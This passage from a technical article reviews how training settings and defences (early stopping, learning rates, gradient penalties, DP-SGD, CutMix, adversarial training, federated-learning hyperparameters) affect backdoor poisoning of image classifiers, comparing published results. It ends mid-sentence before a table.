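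In this example pretraining matters, but so do the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. Li, Koren and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10%, which favours the trigger. The learning rate affects only the length of the gap, not the order. A gap of half an epoch becomes ten epochs when the learning rate is 20 times lower.

Zhu and colleagues took VGG16, an image network pretrained on a large photograph collection, and trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0005. With a patch trigger, the lower rate gave high clean accuracy and low attack success for the first few epochs. Stopping after five epochs at that rate weakened the attack sharply and reduced accuracy somewhat. They note that the networks of Li, Koren and colleagues had neither pretraining nor a low learning rate. Their own VGG16 experiment varied only the learning rate, so it can't separate the effect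 of a low rate from that of pretraining. Doing so would require training the same network with and without pretraining at both rates.

In the same experiment, even with a pretrained network, neither fewer epochs nor a lower rate kept the backdoor out when the trigger was blended, meaning that a faint pattern was mixed into the whole image. A pretrained network has good features for many visual patterns, and some of these features may respond to the trigger as well as to the task. In the terms of the example, pretraining can raise a along with s. A pretrained network can also come with its own backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) hid one in pretrained image networks, where it stayed dormant until the user trained the whole network further on clean data.

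Feature strength may not be the only reason a model learns the task before the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a small set of poisoned examples alone, and the models sometimes failed to learn the backdoor. Mixing the same examples with clean ones from the same task made the backdoor reliable. If every example carries the trigger and the attacker's label, a model can fit them all by always predicting that label. This fails once clean examples are added, and the trigger is then the feature that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Some of the apparent delay in learning the trigger may therefore be time spent learning when the attacker's label applies.

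Pretraining is a good explanation for why the order is often reversed, but a defender can't count on it. The defender also can't check, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues describe early stopping as a moderate defence with no good criterion for when to stop. Engineers usually stop when held-out accuracy peaks, but the models in that study had already learned the trigger by then.

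### Using fast learning to find the poison

If the network learns the trigger first, the examples with the lowest loss early in training are the most likely to be poisoned, so a defender can also use early loss to identify them. Li, Koren and colleagues based their defence, anti-backdoor learning, on this.

They couldn't just remove the low-loss images after a few epochs, because the loss on many clean images soon becomes low too. With a patch trigger on 10% of CIFAR-10, they trained normally for 20 epochs and picked out the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of those were poisoned, when a random pick would have given 10%. So they changed the training to keep the two groups apart. For each example with loss ℓ, the first 20 epochs minimise

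sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above 0.5 and raises it when it falls below. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label, so 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61%. Clean images hover around that level, while poisoned images drop far below it. The poisoned images probably aren't pushed back up because the slope of the loss with respect to the label's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.01 once the loss has fallen to 0.01. The upward push shrinks with the slope, so it has little effect on an image whose loss drops fast enough.

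With this change, all 500 images they picked out were poisoned, but another 4,500 poisoned images remained in the data. When they deleted the 500 and retrained from scratch, the trigger worked every time. Instead, they trained on everything for another 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, they used a very low learning rate to raise the loss on the 500 images while lowering it on the rest. This breaks the link between trigger and label, and 500 images are enough because all the poisoned images share that link.

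Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, slightly above the undefended models' 83.55%. The defence did worst against a trigger made by combining features of ordinary classes, which still succeeded 29.81% of the time.

The method always treats 1% of the data as poisoned, even when none of it is. Li, Koren and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by only 0.7 points (from 89.12% to 88.41%). But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, report a fall from 91.19% to 70.35% for the same defence, and from 99.33% to 83.90% on clean traffic signs. A defender usually doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, so a loss of 21 points on clean data would rule the method out. The two results differ by more than ordinary variation between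 runs would explain, so the defence may depend heavily on details of the set-up. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, also warn that unlearning can remove useful features. They criticise the fixed split because poisoned images that end up among the clean ones stay there. Their own defence keeps revising the split during training.

Later defences still rely on poisoned examples having low loss early in training. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes this as a central inspiration for defences that act during training. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several successors to anti-backdoor learning. One isolates suspicious examples in stages to reduce false alarms, and another, from 2025, uses a causal model to separate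 triggers from the true classes.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues give the network a second, much simpler path from the image to the final classifier, rather than picking out examples. In the CIFAR-10 version, this path has only two layers. When they trained both paths together on poisoned data, the simple path had higher attack success and lower clean accuracy than the main network in the early epochs. This fits the idea that the trigger is the easier pattern to learn, since a path with little capacity learned it first.

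Their defence lets the simple path absorb the backdoor and discards it after training. The early lead isn't enough by itself, because when they added the path and trained as usual, the main network also learned the trigger, and the average success rate over five attacks was 90.79%. Adding four terms to the loss that push the two paths towards different features and different answers brought the average down to 0.48%. Two of the attacks use complicated triggers that the simple path learns more slowly, and against those the defence failed if any one of the four terms was left out. The full defence lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points.

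An attacker who knows about these defences would want a trigger that the network learns slowly. Two of the nine attacks that Li, Koren and colleagues plotted slowed the fall in loss somewhat. But early stopping can keep out a slowly learned trigger, so the attacker would have to make the network learn the trigger at the same pace as the real task. Li, Koren and colleagues knew of no way to do this without controlling the training.

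### Why a high learning rate can erase a trigger

A lower learning rate helps while a model trains on poisoned data. It weakened the backdoor in experiments by Zhu and colleagues and in Granziol and Flynn's residual network. Other researchers recommend a high rate, but for removing a backdoor from an already infected model by training it further on clean data.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, continued training a network on clean data after it had learned a blended backdoor from poisoned CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same as in the original training, the trigger still worked on 97.8% of images after 100 epochs. A schedule that repeatedly raised the rate to 0.1 and lowered it again cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 8.1%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 94%.

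Training on clean images does little to change a network's response to the trigger, because those images don't contain it. A weight v that responds only to the trigger has zero input on clean images, so the loss doesn't affect it and only the regularisation penalty λv² shrinks it. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With λ = 0.0005 and η = 0.001, halving the weight takes about 693,000 steps, or roughly 3,500 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 256. With η = 0.1, it takes about 35 epochs.

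Sha and colleagues found that a constant learning rate of 0.1 removed the backdoor within one epoch, much too fast for the penalty to be the main cause. More likely, the same weights serve both the task and the trigger, so large steps disturb both. Training on the clean images then restores the task but not the trigger. If the training data were poisoned, the poisoned examples would restore the trigger as well.

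A high learning rate can remove backdoors, but it can also reduce clean accuracy if it is never lowered. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied models that engineers keep updating as their data changes. They poisoned 10% of the initial training data and then updated the model 15 times on clean images whose colours drifted a little each time. When they raised the learning rate of the updates from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor kept a success rate above 50% through even one update. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the 15 updates fell from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to zero within each update removed backdoors just as quickly in most cases, and accuracy was 91%.

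Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also proved a supporting theorem for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, like that of the ridge classifier. Further training on clean data brings the model within a distance ε of the clean solution after a number of steps proportional to

α / (ε · (ασₚ + (1 − α)σ_b))

Here α is the poisoning rate, and σₚ and σ_b measure how sharply the poisoned and clean losses curve. If σₚ and σ_b are equal, doubling the poisoning rate doubles the number of steps needed to erase the backdoor. Deep networks followed this pattern only up to a certain poisoning rate. Backdoors survived more steps as the rate rose from a low level to that point, then fewer, and eventually none.

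A defender needs enough trustworthy data for this kind of erasure. When Sha and colleagues used a tenth of the clean training set and a maximum learning rate of 0.1, the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 still worked 95.4% of the time. Raising the maximum to 0.3 removed most backdoors even with so little data, but for the blended trigger it lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A backdoor can also be harder to remove when less of the training data is poisoned. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that at low poisoning rates the network's features for clean and triggered images are tangled together, so breaking the link to the target class requires changing the features as well as retraining the last layer.

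Erasure may also be incomplete. After Sha and colleagues reduced a patch trigger's success rate to 7.3%, they trained the model on poisoned data again. The success rate rose to 93.5% within two epochs, while a model that had never had the backdoor took seven epochs to reach a similar level.

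## Do gradient penalties, noise and data augmentation buy robustness more cheaply?

A backdoored classifier changes its answer when a few pixels change. Instead of limiting the size of the weights or the length of training, a defender can penalise that sensitivity directly. Granziol does this with an input-gradient penalty, which changes the training objective to

E[L] + (κ/2) · E‖∇ₓL‖²

E is the average over the training examples, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient measures how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. A larger κ means a stronger penalty.

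The penalty should affect a small trigger more than the real task. The white square moves an MNIST digit by a distance of 3. If a clean 7 scores −1 and its stamped copy scores +1, the average slope between them is 2/3, or about 0.67. The same change in score between two digits of different classes that lie 10 apart requires an average slope of only 0.2. The penalty squares the slope, so it is about eleven times as large for the trigger. But training measures the gradient only at the training images, and a flexible network can be flat at each of them and steep in between.

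### Why the penalty reduces capacity

For kernel ridge regression, where a smoother classifier already resists small groups of poisoned examples, Granziol breaks the score into waves of different frequencies ω. A high ω means that the score changes over short distances. The classifier reproduces only a share of each wave in the labels:

1 / (1 + λ/σ + κω²)

Here σ is the weight that the kernel gives to that frequency. If λ/σ is 0.1 and there is no gradient penalty, the share is 91% at every frequency. With κ = 0.01, it is 90% at ω = 1 but only 48% at ω = 10. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these shares, so they fall as κ rises, and the classifier loses fine detail, including detail that no attacker planted.

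A linear classifier has no such distinction between frequencies. Its score is w·x, so the gradient of that score is w everywhere, and penalising the squared gradient just adds to the ridge penalty on ‖w‖². A defender with a linear model could get the same effect by raising λ.

This analysis penalises the gradient of the score, whereas the experiments penalise the gradient of the loss. The difference matters for long training. (The following step is not in the paper.) For a linear classifier with loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient of the loss is (w·x − y)w, so the penalty is

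(κ/2) · ‖w‖² · (mean squared error)

This acts like a ridge penalty that weakens as the training error falls. A network that fits all its training images, including the poisoned ones, may therefore end up with little effective penalty.

### Does longer training improve the frontier?

Granziol trained a 110-layer residual network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a small white L near the top-right corner as the trigger. A larger κ reduced attack success, but it always reduced clean accuracy too. Random crops and flips did not protect the network by themselves, but when they were combined with the gradient penalty, the attacker had to poison considerably more of the data. The penalty also weakened a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, and it reduced accuracy by less than it reduced attack success.

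Granziol then compared 90 and 450 epochs of training at a poisoning rate of 2%, with crops and flips:

| κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 3 × 10⁴ | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 10⁵ | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 epochs, raising κ from 3 × 10⁴ to 10⁵ lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and attack success by 65 points. That is a good trade-off, but the table has no row for κ = 0, so it doesn't show how much the penalty lowers clean accuracy overall. Granziol and Flynn's 110-layer network reached 88.9% on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, though not necessarily under the same conditions.

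(These values of κ are specific to the published code, which differentiates the average loss of a batch. With a batch of 128, κ = 10⁵ corresponds to about 1,560 in the formula above, so anyone copying the setting needs to match the batch size too.)

Granziol concludes that longer training improves the accuracy-robustness frontier, which is true in one part of the table. The 450-epoch network with κ = 3 × 10⁴ is 1.4 points more accurate than the 90-epoch network with κ = 10⁴, at almost the same attack success. But the trigger works four times out of five on both, so neither is much use to a defender.

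At κ = 10⁵, the trigger had almost stopped working, but longer training raised attack success by 64 points and clean accuracy by 3.9. The resulting network performs almost the same as the one trained for 90 epochs with κ = 3 × 10⁴, so training five times as long brought practically no benefit. Every 450-epoch network in the table has an attack success rate of at least 70%. A larger κ might lower that rate again, but the table doesn't show whether clean accuracy would then exceed 75.17%.

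This revival doesn't contradict one of Granziol's theorems, in which the network's sensitivity in a penalised direction shrinks exponentially during training. The proof covers only the effect of the penalty and leaves out the ordinary loss, which keeps pushing the network to fit the poisoned images.

The poisoning method may also have favoured the longer runs. In these experiments, the attacker controls the training pipeline, and the code selects a new set of images to poison in every epoch. At a 2% poisoning rate, about 84% of the eligible images carry the trigger at least once in 90 epochs, and practically all of them do in 450. An attacker who can only alter stored data poisons the same 2% of images in every epoch. Granziol also ran experiments with fixed poisoning, and attack success was slightly lower, but those runs lasted 90 epochs and used no augmentation.

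The paper says that the penalty and augmentation together produce the first known networks "immune to data poisoning", but the table doesn't support that. The most robust network in it misclassifies a quarter of clean images and loses its protection if training continues. In a summary for ICML, Granziol says more cautiously that the defence "is not free".

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

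A defender can also limit how much each training example changes the model. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. To counter this, they used DP-SGD, an algorithm designed to keep training data private. It shortens any example's gradient that is longer than C, the clipping norm, to length C. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, with a standard deviation of σC in each direction, where σ is the noise multiplier.

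The difference between poisoned and clean gradients may not last in backdoor attacks. Hong and colleagues took a network already trained on pictures of clothing and trained it further with a white square on 1% of the images. The gradients from the poisoned images were much larger at first, but the gap closed as the network learned the square.

They tested the defence itself on attacks without triggers. One attack tried to make a classifier of shopping records misclassify a particular customer. When the attacker planted a single poisoned record, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut the success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%. When the attacker could plant several, clipping alone never brought the success rate below 94%, although the attacker needed about five records on average instead of one. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

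A backdoor attacker nearly always plants many examples, and they all push the model in a similar direction. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, 5% of them poisoned, and the noise multiplier is 1. Over 100 steps, the poisoned gradients can add up to 500C in the trigger's direction, where C is the clipping norm, while the noise in that direction typically adds up to 10C. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poisoned gradients add up to at most 10C, and the noise can hide them, but it hides rare legitimate patterns just as well.

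The privacy guarantee doesn't add much protection. It limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome to a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance. For k examples, the factor is e^(kε). At ε = 2, one example can change a probability by a factor of up to 7.4, but ten can change it by a factor of up to 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit.

Experiments with DP-SGD against backdoor triggers have produced very different results. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) stamped a patch on CIFAR-10 images from one class and relabelled them as another. With 500 poisoned images and ε = 2, DP-SGD kept attack success at or below 1%. Clean accuracy was 88.67%, only 2.6 points below the undefended model's 91.24%. A related method that adds noise to the labels had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 89.53%.

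Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that DP-SGD sharply reduced clean accuracy and was an unreliable defense. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 70.74%, while average attack success fell only from 97.24% to 75.51%. Attack success was still 99.90% for a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch on 500 images.

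A likely reason for the disagreement is that Razmi and colleagues trained only a small classifier on a pretrained network's frozen features, whereas Gao and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-18 from scratch. Good features let a model learn the task despite the noise, and frozen features can't adapt to the trigger. The number of poisoned images can't explain the disagreement.

Razmi and colleagues found that adding more noise in DP-SGD lowered both accuracy and attack success, but changing the clipping norm had no consistent effect. They suspect that with a low learning rate, high noise and a small clipping norm, the model could barely learn the normal images but still picked up the repetitive trigger. They point out that a defender who doesn't know the attack would find it hard to choose the norm.

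*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports that many defences, including DP-SGD, reduce accuracy as well as attack success, and that an attacker who designs the trigger with the defence in mind can largely withstand them.

Noise can provide a provable guarantee, but this takes much more computation. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), the defender trains many models with DP-SGD, adds noise to each test image and takes a vote. The margin of the vote determines how many training examples an attacker could add or remove, and how much they could change the test image, without changing the answer. The guarantee weakens with more epochs of training. One of the MNIST experiments covers changes to the test image of length 0.2, whereas the white square has a length of 3.

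### Cutting up the trigger

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images to make them more varied. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested two strong forms of it on a ResNet-18 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by area.

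They put a 4-by-4 patch on CIFAR-10 images of the target class, without changing the labels:

| Training | Clean accuracy, all patched | Attack success, all patched | Clean accuracy, 10% patched | Attack success, 10% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong augmentation | 85% | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| Mixup | 85% | 100% | 95% | 42% |
| CutMix | 94% | 36% | 95% | 23% |

CutMix raises accuracy by nine points because the attack, unusually, patches every image in the target class. The network can then learn the patch instead of the class. When it does, it fails on nearly all clean images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set. CutMix restores this lost accuracy. When only 10% of the class is patched, the gain is one point. CutMix therefore does not reduce clean accuracy in these tests, but the trigger still works on a quarter to a third of the images.

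Borgnia and colleagues explain that CutMix can cut the patch apart. It also makes the patch a less reliable sign of the label. If CutMix pastes in a rectangle that covers a quarter of the image and contains the patch, the new image shows the whole patch, but the target label gets only a quarter of the weight. Mixup fades the patch in the same proportion as it reduces the target label's weight, so a more visible patch still goes with a larger share of the target label.

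This seems to conflict with Granziol's finding that augmentation alone doesn't help, but Granziol used only crops and flips, which rarely remove the trigger and never mix labels. Results from Gao and colleagues support this explanation. They also trained with crops and flips, and without any other defence, attacks that put patches on relabelled images still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

Granziol's code makes augmentation look even weaker because it crops and flips each image before stamping the trigger, so the L always appears whole, in the same place and orientation. In ordinary data poisoning, the trigger is already in the stored image, so crops and flips would move it and occasionally cut it off.

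The attacks also differ: Granziol's attacker changes labels, so the network must use the trigger to fit the poisoned images, whereas in Borgnia and colleagues' experiment it can also fit them by recognising their genuine content. Running CutMix on Granziol's poisoned data would show how much the kind of augmentation matters. A trigger spread over the whole image would be a harder test than a patch, because every piece CutMix cuts out would still contain some of it.

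Borgnia and colleagues tested attackers who know about the defence, but only using triggerless poisoning aimed at a single test image. When the attacker took the defence into account, the attack success rate rose from 45% to 72% against mixup and from 1% to 40% against DP-SGD with a high noise level. Against CutMix it fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the attacker can't predict where the cut will be. Each figure comes from only 20 runs.

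### Adversarial training can help the attacker

Adversarial training changes each training image to increase the loss as much as possible within a fixed limit, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Engineers use it to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly to fool a model, even one without a backdoor. For a small change of length ε, the largest possible increase in loss is about ε‖∇ₓL‖. Adversarial training therefore penalises the norm of the gradient, while Granziol's method penalises the squared norm.

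It seems a natural defence against triggers, but Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that it made backdoors easier to plant. They stamped small patches on images of the target class and left the labels correct:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Attack success, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Attack success, adversarial |
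|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 17.2% | 98.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 64.1% | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 3.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy and makes the classifier more vulnerable to backdoors. On CIFAR-10, even a single-pixel trigger succeeded 69.8% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training.

Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint cues that small changes can destroy. A bright patch survives such changes, so it becomes a more useful cue. The label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry exploits the same effect by distorting the poisoned images. Adversarial training does something similar to every image, which works against the defender.

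The effect depends on the attacker leaving the labels correct. A narrower interpretation, given in a review published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), is that adversarially trained networks more readily pick up triggers consistent with an image's class. Manoj and Blum found the opposite with relabelled images. At poisoning rates of 5% and above, attack success was 100% after ordinary training but between 0% and 5% after adversarial training.

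Their training errors suggest why. With adversarial training, the network failed to fit 2% of the training labels when the data was clean and 7% when 5% of it was poisoned. The increase matches the poisoned share, as it would if the network failed to fit almost all the poisoned images. If the trigger is small enough to fall within the permitted changes, the network has to give a clean image and its triggered copy the same label, and it learns the clean label because most of the images are clean. This conflict doesn't arise when the labels are correct.

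Granziol's attacks all change the labels, so the experiments don't show whether the gradient penalty has the same weakness against correct-label attacks. Weng and colleagues tested a related method, Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how fast a network's output can change. Used alone, it cut attack success on MNIST from 17.2% to 5.7% but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 75.6%.

Gao and colleagues replied that the outcome depends on which changes to the images the training allows. For a correct-label patch on CIFAR-10, they let every pixel change by up to a fixed limit. Attack success rose with this limit and was 100% at 12/255, as Weng and colleagues would predict. At 16/255, attack success fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

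Moving pixels worked much better than changing their brightness because it distorts the patch. Attack success fell from 100% to 3.03%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Random movements that lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount left attack success at 45%, so choosing the worst-case movement substantially improved robustness.

Adversarial training that moved pixels failed against a faint picture blended into the whole image, even though the attacker had changed the labels. Training with small brightness changes stopped that trigger, cutting attack success from 98.47% to 4.56% at 87.17% clean accuracy. The journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* likewise concludes that common forms of adversarial training work only against certain trigger patterns. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still treats a conflict between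 adversarial and backdoor robustness as the usual result, and cites several studies in which models that were more robust to some adversarial attacks were more vulnerable to backdoors.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine both kinds of change. Gao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and reduced average attack success to 2.44% over the same seven attacks that had mostly succeeded against DP-SGD. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, which more than triples the number of errors on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the combination lowered accuracy from about 76% to 57%, and one blended trigger still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

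## What changes when training is shared among many clients?

In most of the experiments so far, one defender trained one model on one dataset, so each setting applied to clean and poisoned examples alike. Federated learning separates the two, because each client (a phone, for example) trains on its own data. Google uses this method to improve next-word predictions on its Gboard keyboard. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the clients, which train it for a few epochs and send back the change in the parameters. The server then averages these changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more data.

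An attacker who controls some of the clients controls their training as well as their data, and can alter an update before sending it. The defender can choose only the honest clients' settings. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Simon Lachnit and Ghassan Karame tested how much protection that choice gives. They varied the honest clients' learning rate, batch size, weight decay, number of local epochs and momentum. (Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, so steps grow when successive gradients agree.)

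### Two groups pulling on one model

Lachnit and Karame simplify the problem by treating the honest clients as one group and the malicious clients as another. If a share α of the clients is malicious and each group takes one step, the averaged model is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (1 − α) · η_b · ∇F_b − α · η_m · ∇F_m

Here θ is the list of parameters, F_b and F_m are the losses that the honest (benign) and malicious groups minimise, and η_b and η_m are their learning rates. If the two gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, the combined update moves θ in the malicious group's direction when αη_m > (1 − α)η_b. With 10% of clients malicious (α = 0.1), η_m must be more than nine times η_b.

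This inequality alone doesn't show that a higher honest rate helps, because the attacker could raise the malicious rate by the same factor. But larger steps stop helping the attacker once the malicious clients have fully fitted their poisoned data. (The following calculation is not in the paper.) Let v be the strength of the backdoor, from 0 for none to 1 for the strength that a malicious client reaches in its own copy. Suppose a round of honest training leaves a fraction a of the backdoor in place, while malicious clients always restore it to 1. Averaging gives a new strength of (1 − α)av + α, which settles at

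v = α / (1 − (1 − α)a)

After the attackers leave, the backdoor shrinks by the factor a in every round.

| Fraction a left after honest training | Final strength, 10% malicious | Final strength, 1% malicious | Rounds to halve after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |

Malicious clients can't exceed this limit, however they train, unless they exaggerate their updates. Honest clients lower it by taking larger or more steps. If 100 clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each has about 500. Two epochs with a batch size of 64 then take roughly 15 steps per round, and ten epochs with a batch size of 32 take roughly 150.

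Some effects of training settings reverse when training is shared among many clients. In central training on poisoned data, a higher learning rate or more epochs usually helped the model learn the trigger, because every epoch included the poisoned examples. Honest clients have only clean data, so their extra steps train the model on the real task and gradually remove the backdoor, much as later training on clean data can.

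Lachnit and Karame's second explanation is that large steps and small batches act as regularisation and help the model generalise. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations. Multiplying the honest updates by a constant, without changing the local training, would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the updates alone.

### What each setting did

The main experiments used ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round, so about a third of rounds included no attacker. Lachnit and Karame first trained for 1,000 rounds without an attack, reaching 86.06% clean accuracy. They then let the attackers participate for 200 rounds and continued honest training for another 4,000.

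The four attacks chosen are all recent. A3FL keeps adjusting its trigger to survive the honest clients' attempts to unlearn it. Chameleon trains the model to represent poisoned images much like genuine images of the target class. DarkFed uses synthetic images, so attackers need no data from the real task. FCBA splits the trigger into parts and trains malicious clients on different combinations of them.

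For each value of a setting used by honest clients, they tried several values for malicious clients and recorded the attacker's best result. The table shows the drop in that best attack success rate, averaged over the attack, in percentage points, when they changed the honest clients' setting. Survival is the number of rounds after the attack until the success rate drops below 50% for good.

| Change to honest clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Fall in longest survival |
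|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4 | 52 | 41 | 32 | 87% to 100% |
| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | 13 | 62 | 35 | 27 | over 91% |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 4 | 24 | 67 | unstable | over 70% |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 27 | 47% to 85% |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 10 | 62% to 100% |

A3FL weakened little while the attackers were active, probably because they could keep adapting the trigger to the current model. Once they stopped, the honest clients erased the backdoor much faster. The difference was clearest with weight decay. The larger value lowered A3FL's peak success by only 2 points during the attack, but by 35 points afterwards, and cut its survival by 96%. Weight decay shrinks the backdoor's weights slowly, which probably matters little while malicious clients keep restoring them.

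These changes affect clean accuracy by very different amounts. For A3FL, Chameleon and DarkFed, changing the batch size moved clean accuracy by less than 1 point, and changing the number of local epochs moved it by less than 3. Raising momentum to 0.99 lowered it by up to 24.8 points. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05. But raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 was a poor trade-off on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, where it reduced FCBA's peak success by 19.5 points and clean accuracy by up to 20.8.

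More local training had the largest effect on a plain attack that just stamps images and changes their labels. Increasing honest clients' local training from 2 to 20 epochs reduced this attack's peak success by up to 71 points, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The peak success of IBA, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image, fell by only about 4 points. After the attack ended, IBA's success was lowest with 5 honest epochs and rose with more. Much of IBA's success may not come from a backdoor. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks, found that IBA's triggers worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attackers had poisoned the model.

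Lachnit and Karame also fitted a linear regression to their pooled results, using the five honest settings as predictors. Its R², the share of variation it explains, was 0.19 for success during the attack, 0.16 for success afterwards and 0.17 for survival. More than 80% of the variation is therefore unexplained, although they call the fit moderate. Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of attack and the malicious settings, which the regression leaves out. The regression therefore can't predict how well a particular setting will protect against a particular attack.

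The regression and the separate experiments do agree on the direction of the effects. Local epochs and learning rate had the largest coefficients for success during the attack, and batch size had the largest for survival. Momentum had no statistically significant effect in the regression, so Lachnit and Karame left it at 0.9 afterwards. But the separate experiments did find an effect, and a better reason to leave momentum alone is that changing it greatly reduced accuracy.

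### When the change affects both sides

These benefits depend on changing the honest updates relative to the malicious ones. A server can also have its own learning rate, which multiplies the whole averaged update and so scales both equally. In the calculation above, this rate changes how fast the backdoor approaches its final strength, but not that strength. Dao and colleagues found that raising the rate made the model learn the trigger faster during the attack and forget it faster afterwards. They recommend an intermediate value, from 0.4 to 0.6.

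*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) reports results opposite to Lachnit and Karame's. It studied networks without a server, in which each client averages its model with those of its neighbours. On German traffic signs, with FLAME, a defence that filters out suspicious updates, attack success rose from 10.2% with one local epoch to 36.4% with five and 47.8% with ten. Reducing the batch size from 64 to 16 also raised attack success, from 10.4% to 51.3% with FLAME and from 51.0% to 61.2% with plain averaging.

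Bouchiha and colleagues don't say whether they changed only the honest clients' settings, so the malicious clients may have trained longer too. They suggest that longer local training makes honest updates larger and more varied, especially when clients hold different kinds of data. A filter then has more trouble spotting unusual updates, which would explain why the settings mattered much more with FLAME than without it. So a defender who already filters updates can't assume that more local training will help.

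### Attackers who tune their settings in response

The server announces the honest settings to every client, including the malicious ones, so an attacker can choose its own settings in response. Lachnit and Karame modelled two such attackers. The greedy one looks up the best malicious value for each honest setting separately, while the stronger one searches over all the malicious settings together. They also tested versions of both that had to keep the loss of clean accuracy within 5% to avoid raising suspicion.

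They then looked for the accuracy-robustness frontier against the greedy attacker, using four defences as well as plain averaging. The search covered 24 combinations of honest settings, and one did well across the attacks and defences:

- a learning rate of 0.15, multiplied by 0.999 after each round
- momentum of 0.9
- weight decay of 0.0005
- 10 local epochs
- a batch size of 32

All 24 combinations had at least 10 local epochs and a batch size of at most 32. The frontier therefore compares settings that were already fairly robust, and it doesn't show what a defender gives up by leaving the more common 2 epochs and batch size of 64. A comparison with each attack's original settings gives a better idea. These are the results under plain averaging, where the attacker in the "recommended" columns tuned all the malicious settings together and did not have to preserve accuracy:

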